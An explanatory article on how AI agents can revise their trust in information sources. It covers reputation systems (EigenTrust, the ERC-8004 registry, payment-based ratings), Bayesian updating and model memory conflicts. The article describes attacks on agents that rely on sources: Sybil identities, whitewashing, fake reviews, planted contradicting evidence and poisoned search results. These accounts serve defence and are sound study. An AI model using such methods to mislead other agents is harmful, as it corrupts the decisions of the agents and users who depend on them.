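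A strict demand for confirmation also delays action on true warnings. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) instructed agents not to rule out a business over a reported hazard without independent support. This reduced the success rate of fake reviews from 68.4 to 3.6 percent against attackers who didn't adapt to the rule. But an agent following this instruction would also keep recommending a dangerous business if only one honest customer had reported the danger.

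### Probation

As a compromise, an agent that catches an error can keep using the source but check more of its claims for a while. If those claims turn out to be right, the agent can return to its usual rate of checking.

BOINC, a system that runs scientific calculations on volunteers' computers, works roughly this way. Its server can send the same job to a second computer and compare the answers, but doing this every time would at least double the work. According to *Job replication* in BOINC's documentation, the server can instead decide at random whether to repeat a job, with a probability that depends on the computer's measured error rate. It seldom rechecks a computer that has made few errors.

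The rule for single claims can't justify random checks, because an agent following it checks either all claims of a given kind or none. The benefit of random checks is that they help the agent judge later claims. In the change-point detection example, the error rate would rise from 2 to 50 percent if somebody took over the source. Suppose that each false claim does 10 units of harm and each check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. No single claim is worth checking, but the agent checks 5 percent of them anyway and catches an error.

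If somebody has taken over the source and the agent keeps checking at its usual rate, an average of 19 false claims will get past it before it catches the next one, a loss of 190 units. If it checks half the claims instead, an average of one will get past it, a loss of 10. If nothing has changed, checking half of the next 20 claims uses 9 more units than checking at the usual rate. Probation is therefore worthwhile once the chance of a takeover reaches about 5 percent, which was the chance after a single error in that example.

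An honest source loses much less under probation than under exclusion, because the agent can still use it and keeps learning whether it has improved. A competitor who makes the source look wrong can create some extra work for the agent but can't get the source excluded.

An on-off attacker can still get through probation by answering trivial questions correctly. The agent can limit the damage by always checking claims above a certain stake, whatever the source's score. In the earlier example of a lie with 40 units at stake, a check uses 1 unit and saves about 0.8 on average if the source is honest, so protection against the lie takes a net of only about 0.2 units per claim.

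## The case for sharing reputations among agents

An agent that relies only on its own checks will meet most sources too rarely to judge them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined AI agents' payments for online services and found that in 51.1 percent of cases a buyer had paid a given provider only once. The Beta rule gives a source a score of 0.67 after one right claim and 0.33 after one wrong claim, whether the source is excellent or mediocre. If a hundred agents have each checked one claim and pool their results, they can easily tell a reliability of 0.95 from one of 0.6. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) observes that some agents now also deal with unknown counterparts on the open internet. An agent often has no record of its own for these counterparts.

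Pooling also lets one agent's discovery protect the others. In the earlier takeover example, an agent that checks 5 percent of a source's claims accepts 19 false ones on average before it catches one. Twenty such agents working separately accept an average of 380 in total. If the first agent to catch an error warns the rest and they respond at once, the whole group accepts an average of 19.

A shared record can also strengthen deterrence. A source with 19 units of future income to lose from one agent has 1,900 to lose from a hundred agents that share their records. This deters it from lying to a few of them, but a lie told to all hundred at once may earn a hundred times as much.

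### How EigenTrust combines opinions

Agents that share reports need to know whose reports to believe. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed giving more weight to the opinions of participants who are themselves trusted. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered requests with fake files. It has four steps:

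1. Each participant i gives every other participant j a local score, s_ij, equal to the number of good files received from j minus the number of bad ones.
2. Participant i replaces its negative scores with zero and divides each score by their total, so that its scores add up to 1. This normalisation stops anyone from gaining influence by awarding enormous scores.
3. The system gives everyone an equal share of trust to start with. It then recalculates each participant's trust as the average of the scores that others give it, weighted by how much trust those others have, and repeats this until the numbers settle.
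4. In every round, the system also reserves a fixed share a of all trust for a few pre-trusted participants, such as the network's founders.

Suppose agents A, B and C have checked one another's claims. The table gives each agent's local scores, followed by the normalised ones.

| Agent giving the score | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 right, 1 wrong: 8 → 0.8 | 3 right, 1 wrong: 2 → 0.2 |
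| B | 6 right: 6 → 1 | – | 1 right, 3 wrong: −2 → 0 |
| C | 2 right: 2 → 0.5 | 2 right: 2 → 0.5 | – |

Each agent starts with a trust of 1/3. In the first round, A receives all of B's trust and half of C's, which makes 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. Without any pre-trusted agents, the averaging goes as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.067 |
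| 2 | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.423 | 0.093 |
| Settled | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 |

These numbers are shares of trust, not probabilities. If all three agents were perfect and rated one another equally, each would end with 1/3. An agent can use the shares to choose between sources, but not to decide whether a claim is worth checking.

EigenTrust is also poor at passing on warnings. B caught C in three errors out of four, but after normalisation B's score for C is zero, the same as if the two had never interacted. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. One benefit is that a false complaint hurts an honest participant no more than silence would.

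Pre-trusted participants are meant to limit how much trust a group can gain when its members praise one another. Suppose C creates a fake agent D, and the two give all their trust to each other. In every round a fifth of A's trust flows to C and none comes back, so without pre-trusted agents C and D end up with all the trust. If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.3, they end up with 0.23 between them, compared with 0.08 for C if it had behaved honestly. Adding more fake agents doesn't increase the group's total, because all of it comes through A's rating of C. But if a is 0.1, the pair still ends up with 0.51. Raising a gives more protection but makes the result depend more on a few chosen participants and less on the pooled record.

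In simulations with 40 percent malicious participants, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87 percent to about 10 percent, and honest users' mistakes accounted for much of what was left. Attackers did better when they served some genuine files. The most efficient attack used two groups of participants, one serving only genuine files and the other only fakes. The first group earned trust and passed it to the second, so 500 genuine uploads led to about 5,000 fake downloads. This attack exploits the algorithm's central assumption that someone who provides good files also gives honest opinions. Kamvar and colleagues also say that EigenTrust doesn't address a participant who sends a virus once in every hundred requests.

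### Attacks with false names

Most attacks on shared reputations depend on new identities being easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one person uses many false identities to fake independent support. If a pool counts every report equally under the Beta rule, fifty fake customers who each report a correct claim give a new source a score of 0.98. If they each report an error instead, they lower the score of an honest source with fifty correct claims from 0.98 to 0.50. An attacker can also plant evidence against a true claim so that an honest agent reports it as an error.

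A source can limit any penalty by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Under the asymmetric rule described earlier, a source that lies at a score of 0.9 needs 34 right answers to recover. A new source starting at 0.5 needs 32 to reach 0.9, so a new name hardly helps after one lie. But if the penalty grows with each lie until recovery takes 200 right answers, the source can change its name and need only 32. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that making losses larger than gains works only if identities have a cost.

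Somebody therefore has to make new names hard to get. Prost cites a 2002 result by John Douceur that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. EigenTrust sends a tenth of all requests to participants whose trust score is zero, so that newcomers can prove themselves, but an attacker with thousands of names can crowd honest newcomers out of that tenth. Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring anyone who joins to solve a puzzle that a computer can't, but this doesn't help in a network of AI agents.

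### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the harm to a community when people can freely take new names. Players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the past behaviour attached to a name, and newcomers replace a fraction of the players each period.

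When names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who has just defected. But a player who can change names at will can defect, collect the extra unit of payoff and return as a newcomer. Permanent punishment by the whole community would deter this, but only until someone first defects by mistake.

The solution is for newcomers to pay dues. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability q. Suppose a tenth of the players leave in each period. A newcomer meets an established player nine times in ten and then loses 2 if exploited, for an average loss of 1.8q. An established player meets a newcomer one time in ten and gains 1 by exploiting it, for an average gain of 0.1q. Starting again under a new name therefore costs 1.9q, and a cheat has a 90 percent chance of still being in the game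 to pay it. To cancel the 1 unit gained by cheating, the dues must satisfy

0.9 × 1.9 × q = 1

which gives q = 0.58. This wastes about 5 percent of what the community would gain from full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better.

Honest newcomers owe these dues too, because nobody can tell them from cheats with new names. For an agent's sources, the equivalent is a period when the agent checks everything a new source provides, or when the source answers for free. Free answers are closer to the best arrangement in the model, where part of what the newcomer loses goes to the established player. Schemes that start newcomers with low stakes waste more.

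An entry fee would let everyone trust newcomers from the start, but it would be harder on poor newcomers than on rich ones. Friedman and Resnick consider a case where money is worth a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones. In the example above, the fee would then have to exceed 100 to deter rich players from cheating, but a poor player can expect to gain only 10 from taking part. On the web, a fee high enough to stop a well-funded propaganda operation would probably shut out a small local newspaper.

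Their preferred solution is a certificate that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the certificate without seeing the name on it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. A cheat then can't return under a second certified name, and nobody learns who is behind the first. The intermediary must be able to recognise a repeat applicant, which is harder when the applicants are websites and software agents, because one person can legitimately own dozens of them.

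### Why one score for everyone fails

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that symmetric reputation scores, a large class, can't resist Sybil attacks. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so it would stay the same if all the participants exchanged names. EigenTrust without its pre-trusted participants is an example. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* builds on Cheng and Friedman's work.

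In the proof, an attacker creates one false identity for every real participant and copies the real participants' ratings of one another onto the false identities. The ratings now form two identical networks, so a symmetric score must be the same for each false identity and the participant it copies. The attacker therefore controls an identity with the same score as the most trusted participant.

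A score can avoid this result if it is calculated from a particular starting point, such as the agent that is asking. *MeritRank* (2022) describes personalised systems in which a source gets a positive score only if a chain of ratings leads from the asking agent to it. No honest agent has rated anyone in the copied network, so everyone in it scores zero.

One personalised method treats each rating as a pipe, wider for higher ratings, and scores a source by the maximum flow that can reach it from the asking agent. The narrowest points along the way limit this flow. An attacker who has earned a flow of 5 can pass it on to false identities, but none of them can score above 5.

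An attacker can create any number of such identities, though. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's standards and still lets an attacker gain without limit, because a thousand identities can each score 5. If an agent risks 10 units on any source with that score, it may risk 10,000 on one attacker. It should therefore limit the total it risks on all sources whose standing comes through the same link.

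### A registry that pays little attention to who is rating

ERC-8004 is a public registry of AI agents and the ratings others have given them. It started on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls, on 29 January 2026, and soon ran on BNB Smart Chain and Base too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the registry's records on all three chains up to 13 May, including 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3 to 15 percent of the registered agents, depending on the chain, had a valid file listing a service that others could use.

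The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Anyone else can rate an agent without having dealt with it. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings came without proof of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment these agents' customers would normally make.

A reader who averages the ratings is very easy to fool. The registry accepts values up to 10^38, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought it to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent such extreme swings, but the typical agent would still need only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90, because most agents have very few ratings. On Base, leaving a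 rating cost about $0.0027, while the typical agent had received $0.70 in payments.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by identifying the account that first funded each reviewer's account, then flagging groups with the same first funder. A shared funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a company might fund accounts for many separate customers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
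|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that keep some others | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

Flagged ratings inflated scores only on Ethereum. On BNB Smart Chain they lowered scores, probably because most ratings there were between 70 and 80. Many of the flagged groups gave long lists of agents the same few scores and labels, which looks more like automated filler than promotion. The greater harm is that most rated agents on two of the chains appeared to have a reputation but had hardly any genuine evidence behind it.

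The registry's specification warns against unfiltered averages but leaves filtering to other services, few of which had appeared. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, a median instead of an average, proof that a real transaction took place, a price for influence that rises with the stakes, and a limit on the combined influence of accounts with the same funder. They also recommend that the registry separate working agents from empty registrations. A median alone wouldn't help much because it follows the majority, and more than nine in ten ratings on Base were flagged.

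### Ratings built from payments

Ramji and colleagues use payments instead of reviews as evidence of trust. Their data came from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request when making it. The data covered 157 days in 2026 and included 66 million payments, typically of one cent each, worth $6.1 million in total.

Their system, Anduin, rates a provider that a buyer has never used by following chains of payments. The chain runs from the buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the new provider. Suppose the buyer has paid its known provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to the new one, and a second customer has paid each of them $1. Anduin has three ways to score the new provider:

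- The flow rating is the maximum flow through the whole network. Only $4 leaves the buyer, so the score is 4.
- The sum rating calculates a flow for each customer separately and adds them up. The first customer contributes 4 and the second 1, so the score is 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers the two providers share, and lets any customer use the enlarged amount. The limit is now $8, and the score is 8.

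An attacker can create any number of false customers and have them pay its own provider, losing only the transaction fees. But to connect those customers to the buyer, it has to pay providers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three ratings, the attacker's score can't exceed the amount it pays those providers, however many false identities it uses.

They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider for the first time. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first among an average of 381 candidates, and what it would cost to push a false provider up all 813 lists. One of the two simpler methods counts all of a provider's customers, and the other counts only those who share a known provider with the buyer.

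| Method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating predicts about as well as the count of shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The flow rating predicts badly because the buyer's own spending caps so many providers at the same score. Manipulating the amplified rating would cost 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent, but an attacker needn't target them all. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3 percent of what that buyer had spent. The attacker also receives services for its money, so its real loss is smaller if it can use them.

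Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer with no history, or any provider that none of the relevant customers has used. It mixes up the preferences of agents that share a wallet. It also assumes the providers a buyer already pays are honest, although these are often the ones an agent has reason to doubt after catching an error.

Anduin's main weakness for trust revision is that a payment shows only that somebody bought an answer. The test measured whether the ratings predicted the next purchase, but a buyer may purchase from a provider whose data are wrong. A caught error also doesn't lower the provider's rating. Old payments keep counting until they fall outside the period Anduin considers, which was 90 days in the main test, so a provider that turns dishonest can benefit from its earlier sales for months.

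### How Wikipedia downgrades a source

Wikipedia's editors have built a shared record of a different kind, in which people argue about the evidence before they change a rating. Their list of "perennial sources" covers publications whose reliability they have debated repeatedly, and it has five main grades:

- Editors can normally cite a *generally reliable* source within its area of expertise.
- *No consensus* means that editors disagree or that the answer depends on the case.
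- Editors should normally avoid a *generally unreliable* source, though there are exceptions, such as an expert's own blog.
- Editors may hardly ever cite a *deprecated* source, and the software may warn anyone who tries to add it.
- The software blocks links to a *blacklisted* source, usually because people have spammed or abused them.

A downgrade usually begins when an editor posts examples of errors on a public noticeboard. For a serious step such as deprecation, editors hold a formal request for comment, typically open for about a month. Someone who took no part then summarizes the result, weighing the quality of the arguments more than the number of people on each side. This gives some protection against Sybil attacks, since fifty accounts that repeat one weak argument should count for little. Other editors also investigate people suspected of using several accounts.

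A source's grade can differ by subject and by period. Wikipedia editors rate Fox News lower on politics and science than on other news. They treat the technology site CNET as generally reliable before its sale to Red Ventures in 2020, but generally unreliable from late 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

Any Wikipedia editor can reopen a decision about a source by pointing to new evidence, changed circumstances or a new argument. The Daily Mail became the first deprecated source in 2017, and editors upheld the decision after a challenge in 2018. Wikipedia's list of graded sources also marks a discussion as stale after about four years without a new one. The old grade stands, but readers can see that it rests on old evidence. Absence from the list implies nothing about a source's quality, whereas EigenTrust doesn't distinguish unknown sources from bad ones.

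This procedure is far too slow for an API that breaks overnight, and it covers only a few hundred of the web's sources. It also works only if people can find the evidence. In simulations, the reputation system that Prost designed for scientific publishing could rarely determine whether a criticism was justified, because the evidence it needed was seldom available.

### Combining a shared score with experience

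Kamvar and colleagues suggest a simple mixture, in which d is a number between 0 and 1:

personal score = d × shared score + (1 − d) × own score

A participant can then avoid someone who has treated it badly, even if that person treats everyone else well. But a fixed d gives the agent's own experience the same weight after one claim as after a thousand.

A better method is to use the shared score as the base rate in Jøsang and Haller's formula, where C sets how many observations that score counts as. Suppose the shared score is 0.95, and the agent's own checks have found one claim right and two wrong. The combined score is 0.93 if C is 100, 0.81 if C is 10, and 0.49 if C is 1. As the agent checks more claims, its own results count for more of the combined score.

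C should reflect how many independent reviewers have actually dealt with the source. For a typical agent in the ERC-8004 registry, C should be close to zero, however many ratings the registry displays. For a record kept by identifiable organisations that log their checks, C could be in the hundreds. C should be smaller if the shared score covers other kinds of claim than the one being checked, since a good reputation in one skill may not carry over to another.

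An agent should report to the pool only what it observed itself. If it reports a score that already includes the shared score, the pool counts some of its old evidence again as new. When the agent combines the shared score with its own observations, it should first remove its own reports from the shared score.

Evidence of an error is the most useful thing for agents to share. If an agent reports the Husted error along with the two dates that expose it, any other agent can confirm it without trusting the reporter. When a complaint comes without evidence, the agent that receives it can put the source on probation.

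## Whether the agent can tell who was wrong

All of these rules apply when the agent judges a source's claim to be false, but that judgment may be wrong. The agent's check may have failed, its own knowledge may be out of date, or somebody may have planted evidence against a true claim. In each case, the agent lowers its trust in a source that was right.

### How often a flag is a false alarm

Suppose a source is wrong on 2 percent of its claims, and the agent's check flags 90 percent of false claims and 5 percent of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the check flags 18 of the 20 false ones and 49 of the 980 true ones. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 percent, mark a real error.

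The better the source, the less a flag means:

| Source's error rate | Chance that a flag marks a real error |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |

An agent can soften its update by counting the flag as 0.27 of an error and 0.73 of a correct claim. Under the Beta rule, trust in a source with fifty correct claims then falls from 0.981 to 0.976 instead of 0.962.

Over a long record, false alarms do more damage. The check flags 6.7 percent of this source's claims, so an agent that counts every flag as an error will settle on a score of about 0.93 for a source that is right 98 percent of the time. The asymmetric rule that halves the score after each error gives the source an average of 0.58, compared with 0.83 if the check were perfect. An agent that knows how often its check fails can correct for this:

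error rate = (share of claims flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true figure. The agent can estimate the false-alarm rate by running its check on claims it knows to be true.

False alarms also weaken conclusions about motive. In the earlier example with careful, careless and deceptive sources, a real error on a profitable claim raised the probability of deception from 2 to 35 percent, but a flag from this check raises it only to 17 percent.

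A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both checks have the same failure rates, a second flag raises the chance of a real error from 27 to 87 percent. If the second check finds no error, the chance falls to 4 percent. Asking the same model again is much less useful, because a gap in its knowledge will probably cause the same mistake both times.

### Judging the claim and the source together

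Often an agent has no outside way to learn whether a claim is true and can only compare it with what it already believes. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call adjusting trust this way belief-based updating. They contrast it with outcome-based updating, which works for something like a pregnancy test because the agent eventually learns the truth. If a stranger says the Earth is flat, a belief-based learner finds the idea very slightly more probable and trusts the stranger less.

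In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann model this reasoning by comparing truth-tellers, who are always right, with randomizers, who flip a coin to decide what to say. The hearer treats the source's reliability as fixed, and a less plausible claim needs a more reliable source. In a later model of theirs, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, the hearer doesn't know which kind of source is speaking and uses the claim itself as a clue.

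Suppose a company replaced its chief executive after an agent's training data ended. The agent is 95 percent sure that she still has the job. A source says, truthfully, that she has left. The agent thought the source had an 80 percent chance of being a truth-teller and a 20 percent chance of being a randomizer, so it expected 90 percent of the source's claims to be right. It now has two explanations for the report:

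- The source is a truth-teller and she has left: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.
- The source is a randomizer that happened to say so: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The probability that the source is a truth-teller therefore falls from 80 percent to 29 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.14). The probability that she has left rises from 5 to 32 percent, which includes the small chance that a randomizer guessed right.

Erik Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability x from 0, for a source that is always wrong, to 1. If B is the agent's belief in the claim before the report and T is its average trust in the source, then

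new belief = T × B ÷ (T × B + (1 − T) × (1 − B))

The agent also multiplies the weight it gives each possible reliability x by x × B + (1 − x) × (1 − B), the probability that a source of that reliability would make the report. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the agent starts with a Beta distribution based on eight right claims and no errors, its initial trust is again 0.90. The report changes its average trust as much as adding 0.32 of a right claim and 0.68 of a wrong one would.

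| | Before the report | After, Bovens and Hartmann | After, Olsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that she has left | 5% | 32% | 32% |
| Expected share of right claims from the source | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

In both models, the agent's trust in a truthful source falls. It falls further in Bovens and Hartmann's model because truth-tellers there never err, so one implausible claim is strong evidence that the source is a randomizer.

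The damage grows if the source goes on to report other changes the agent has missed. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that each of these reports is false too. Under Olsson's model, the agent's trust in the source falls to 0.63 after five true reports and to 0.50 after nine. At 0.50, a report from the source no longer changes the agent's beliefs. After a tenth true report, trust is below 0.50, and the agent treats the source's claims as evidence for the opposite.

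### What happens over many rounds

Von Sydow and colleagues tested Olsson's model in simulations with 50 learners who had to judge a hypothesis that was in fact true. The learners started with a belief of 0.5 and an average trust of about 0.66, and occasionally received evidence over 50 rounds. Some updated their trust and others kept it fixed. In each case, the simulation compared isolated learners with learners who received the same evidence but could also pass on their conclusions.

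When the evidence was right 66 percent of the time, learners who communicated and updated their trust were closest to the truth on average after about 20 rounds. Learners who communicated but kept their trust fixed came next, followed by the two isolated groups. The second group later overtook the first, which had sometimes split into camps with opposite beliefs, even though nothing in the model gave learners a motive to take sides. Each camp treated information from the other as a reason to believe the reverse. Von Sydow and colleagues expect isolated learners with fixed trust to do best in the very long run, though they didn't simulate that far.

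This comparison favours fixed trust somewhat, because the fixed value happened to match the true reliability of the evidence. When the evidence was right 90 percent of the time, no lasting split appeared and communicating updaters reached the truth fastest. When it was right only 33 percent of the time, every group moved towards the wrong answer. Olsson's model allows a learner to discover that a source is usually wrong, but not if the learner starts out trusting the source and has nothing else to go on. Earlier simulations by the same researchers suggest that some accurate prior knowledge gives trust updating a modest advantage.

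Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, show how a learner can end up believing only one body of testimony. In their example, the learner starts out 60 percent confident that a channel is trustworthy. Each new instalment of testimony has a probability of 80 percent if the channel is trustworthy and 20 percent if it is not. Three updates raise the learner's confidence to 86, then 96, then 99 percent, although the learner never checks the testimony against the world. This can happen even if the instalments repeat one another.

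Asher and Hunter then assume that the learner doubts whatever the channel leaves out, in proportion to its trust in the channel. The probability of any evidence found only elsewhere then goes to zero, and the learner can never learn a hypothesis that depends on such evidence. They argue that higher-level tests, such as whether other sources agree, may not help if the channel provides an answer to every objection.

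The result depends on treating each instalment as evidence that the channel is trustworthy. A propaganda channel would publish its next instalment whatever the truth was, so a careful learner should consider the instalment about equally probable whether or not the channel is trustworthy, and keep its confidence at 60 percent. An agent can easily make the same mistake if it saves notes from one website and later marks that site's claims as correct because they match the notes.

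### What people do

Collins and colleagues found in a set of experiments that people, without being asked to, changed their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was, and gave a claim more weight when the source seemed more reliable. This shows that belief-based updating comes naturally to people, but it doesn't show that such updating leads them to true beliefs.

Knowing a source's exact reliability doesn't remove the difficulty. In one psychology experiment, 204 participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out on 75 percent of plays and the other on 25 percent. They never saw the result of a play, but heard it from one of three computerised informants, which they knew told the truth 100, 75 and 50 percent of the time.

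Participants learned most from the informant that was always truthful, as they should have. But they also learned from the one that was right half the time, even though its reports carried no information. They may not have realised that it was no better than guessing, since nobody told them so. They learned more from the truthful informant when an unreliable one had just spoken.

Language models can make a similar mistake. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered questions that guessing would get right 25 percent of the time. They were given hints from a source and told how accurate it was. On average, both moved towards the hint even when the stated accuracy was 25 percent or lower.

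### When the agent's own memory is out of date

A language model's training data stops at some date, so a true report of later events can look like an error. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), ChatGPT said the capture hadn't happened, and Perplexity suggested that the reports were probably misinformation. Two days after the capture, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. CJR therefore puts more blame on the chatbots' failure to search than on their old training data.

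Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test in which Google's Gemini 3, without internet access, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trying to trick it about the date. It accepted the date once it could search. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* found that, with search access, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after considering possibilities such as a wrong system clock.

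Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, measured how well a model can use its memory to tell lies from true updates. They gave small language models a stream of true and false claims and compared the probability each model assigned to a claim with the probability it assigned to its own answer. At the threshold they used, a large gap flagged 77 percent of lies about facts the model knew, but also 75 percent of true updates to such facts. If lies and updates are equally common, blaming the source after such a conflict is little better than chance.

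They also had two other models judge the claims. The instructions said that any source text supplied with a claim was correct.

| Type of claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True update to a known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| True update to a known fact, without a source | 4% | 1% |

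When claims had no source, phi4 rejected true updates slightly more often than lies, so an agent could not tell who was wrong from phi4's rejection of a claim about a known fact. Even when claims had a source, both models rejected most true updates.

These are small models, and newer large ones may do better. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to mark answers against a supplied key, then replaced the key's answers with wrong ones. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. The drop almost disappeared when the new key matched a model's own mistaken belief. The models' memories were mostly right, so the test measures how strongly memory overrides instructions, not how often memory misleads.

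Models that use tools often make the opposite mistake and believe a tool that is wrong. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) found that four small models kept a correct answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of cases when a tool contradicted it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) shows that outdated documents can lead a model to give wrong answers to questions it gets right without them. An agent may therefore combine a model that believes every tool with a checker model that rejects whatever contradicts its memory.

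The fault may also lie in how the agent used the source. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists choosing the wrong tool, passing it the wrong arguments and misreading its output as causes of conflict. If an agent asks an API for yesterday's exchange rate when it needs today's, the correct answer will look wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an operator who sees only the final answer may retrain a model when the real problem is a poisoned memory. A log of each call and its result makes both mistakes easier to find.

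### Planted contradictions

Bad-mouthing usually means making false complaints about an honest source. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) avoids these complaints by having agents exchange no recommendations, while *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) filters them out. In the second paper's simulations, honest devices mostly rated an honest provider above 0.7, which made the attackers' low ratings stand out.

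Neither defence works if the attacker plants false evidence where the agent's own check will find it. Suppose the attacker targets a fifth of the true claims from the source with a 2 percent error rate. The check now flags 24 percent of the source's true claims instead of 5 percent, and only 7 percent of flags mark a real error. If the agent counts every flag against the source, the source's Beta score settles near 0.75, and its average score under the asymmetric rule is 0.23. The correction formula fails too, because the agent doesn't know the false-alarm rate has risen. With the old rate, the formula estimates the source's error rate at 24 percent instead of 2 percent.

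The agent can defend itself by remembering that a contradiction is evidence against both sides. Suppose a source with a trust score of 0.96 disagrees with an unknown page, which the agent scores at 0.6, on a yes-or-no question. The chance that the trusted source is the one in error is

(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.4) = 0.024 ÷ 0.408

or about 6 percent. The agent should count the disagreement as 0.06 of an error for the trusted source and 0.94 for the page. Ten such pages would raise the chance to 71 percent if they were independent, but ten copies of one page leave it at 6 percent.

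### Leaving the question open

An agent that can't tell who was wrong can record the claim as disputed and wait for independent evidence. Annotators who reviewed conflicts for Varlamov and colleagues generally preferred an answer that admitted the disagreement to one that silently picked a side. The agent should put the source on probation while waiting, because a dishonest source would otherwise keep its full score.

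Waiting to decide who was wrong helps only if someone looks for more evidence. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) planted a false page at the top of search results, and GPT-5 made barely more tool calls per question with the page there (6.61 on average) than without it (6.45). Agents may therefore need an explicit instruction to search again after a conflict.

The agent should also consider lowering trust in its own memory. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance that its memory is stale on facts that change. It expects its memory to be right about those facts half the time if stale and 98 percent of the time otherwise. It also sees a 10 percent chance that a source is bad, and expects the source to be right half the time if bad and 95 percent of the time otherwise. The source then contradicts the agent's memory on three yes-or-no facts in a row.

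An agent that considers that its memory might be stale puts the probability that the source is bad at 35 percent, rather than the 98 percent it would reach otherwise, and the probability that its memory is stale at 71 percent. It can separate the two explanations by asking the source about facts that can't have changed, such as historical dates. If the source agrees with the agent's memory on five of these, the probability that the source is bad falls to about 2 percent. Correct answers to harmless questions are good evidence against carelessness, but not against deception.

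Outside evidence can settle which side was wrong, as long as an attacker doesn't control it. Metales and Grabenheinrich let their system accept a claim that conflicted with its memory if a trusted source confirmed it. When trusted sources confirmed every true claim, the system learned 98 percent of true updates instead of 24 percent. When sources covered only half the claims and the attacker planted sources confirming 30 percent of the lies about known facts, the system learned 29 percent of those lies instead of 8 percent. It then performed worse than a system that relied on the judge alone.

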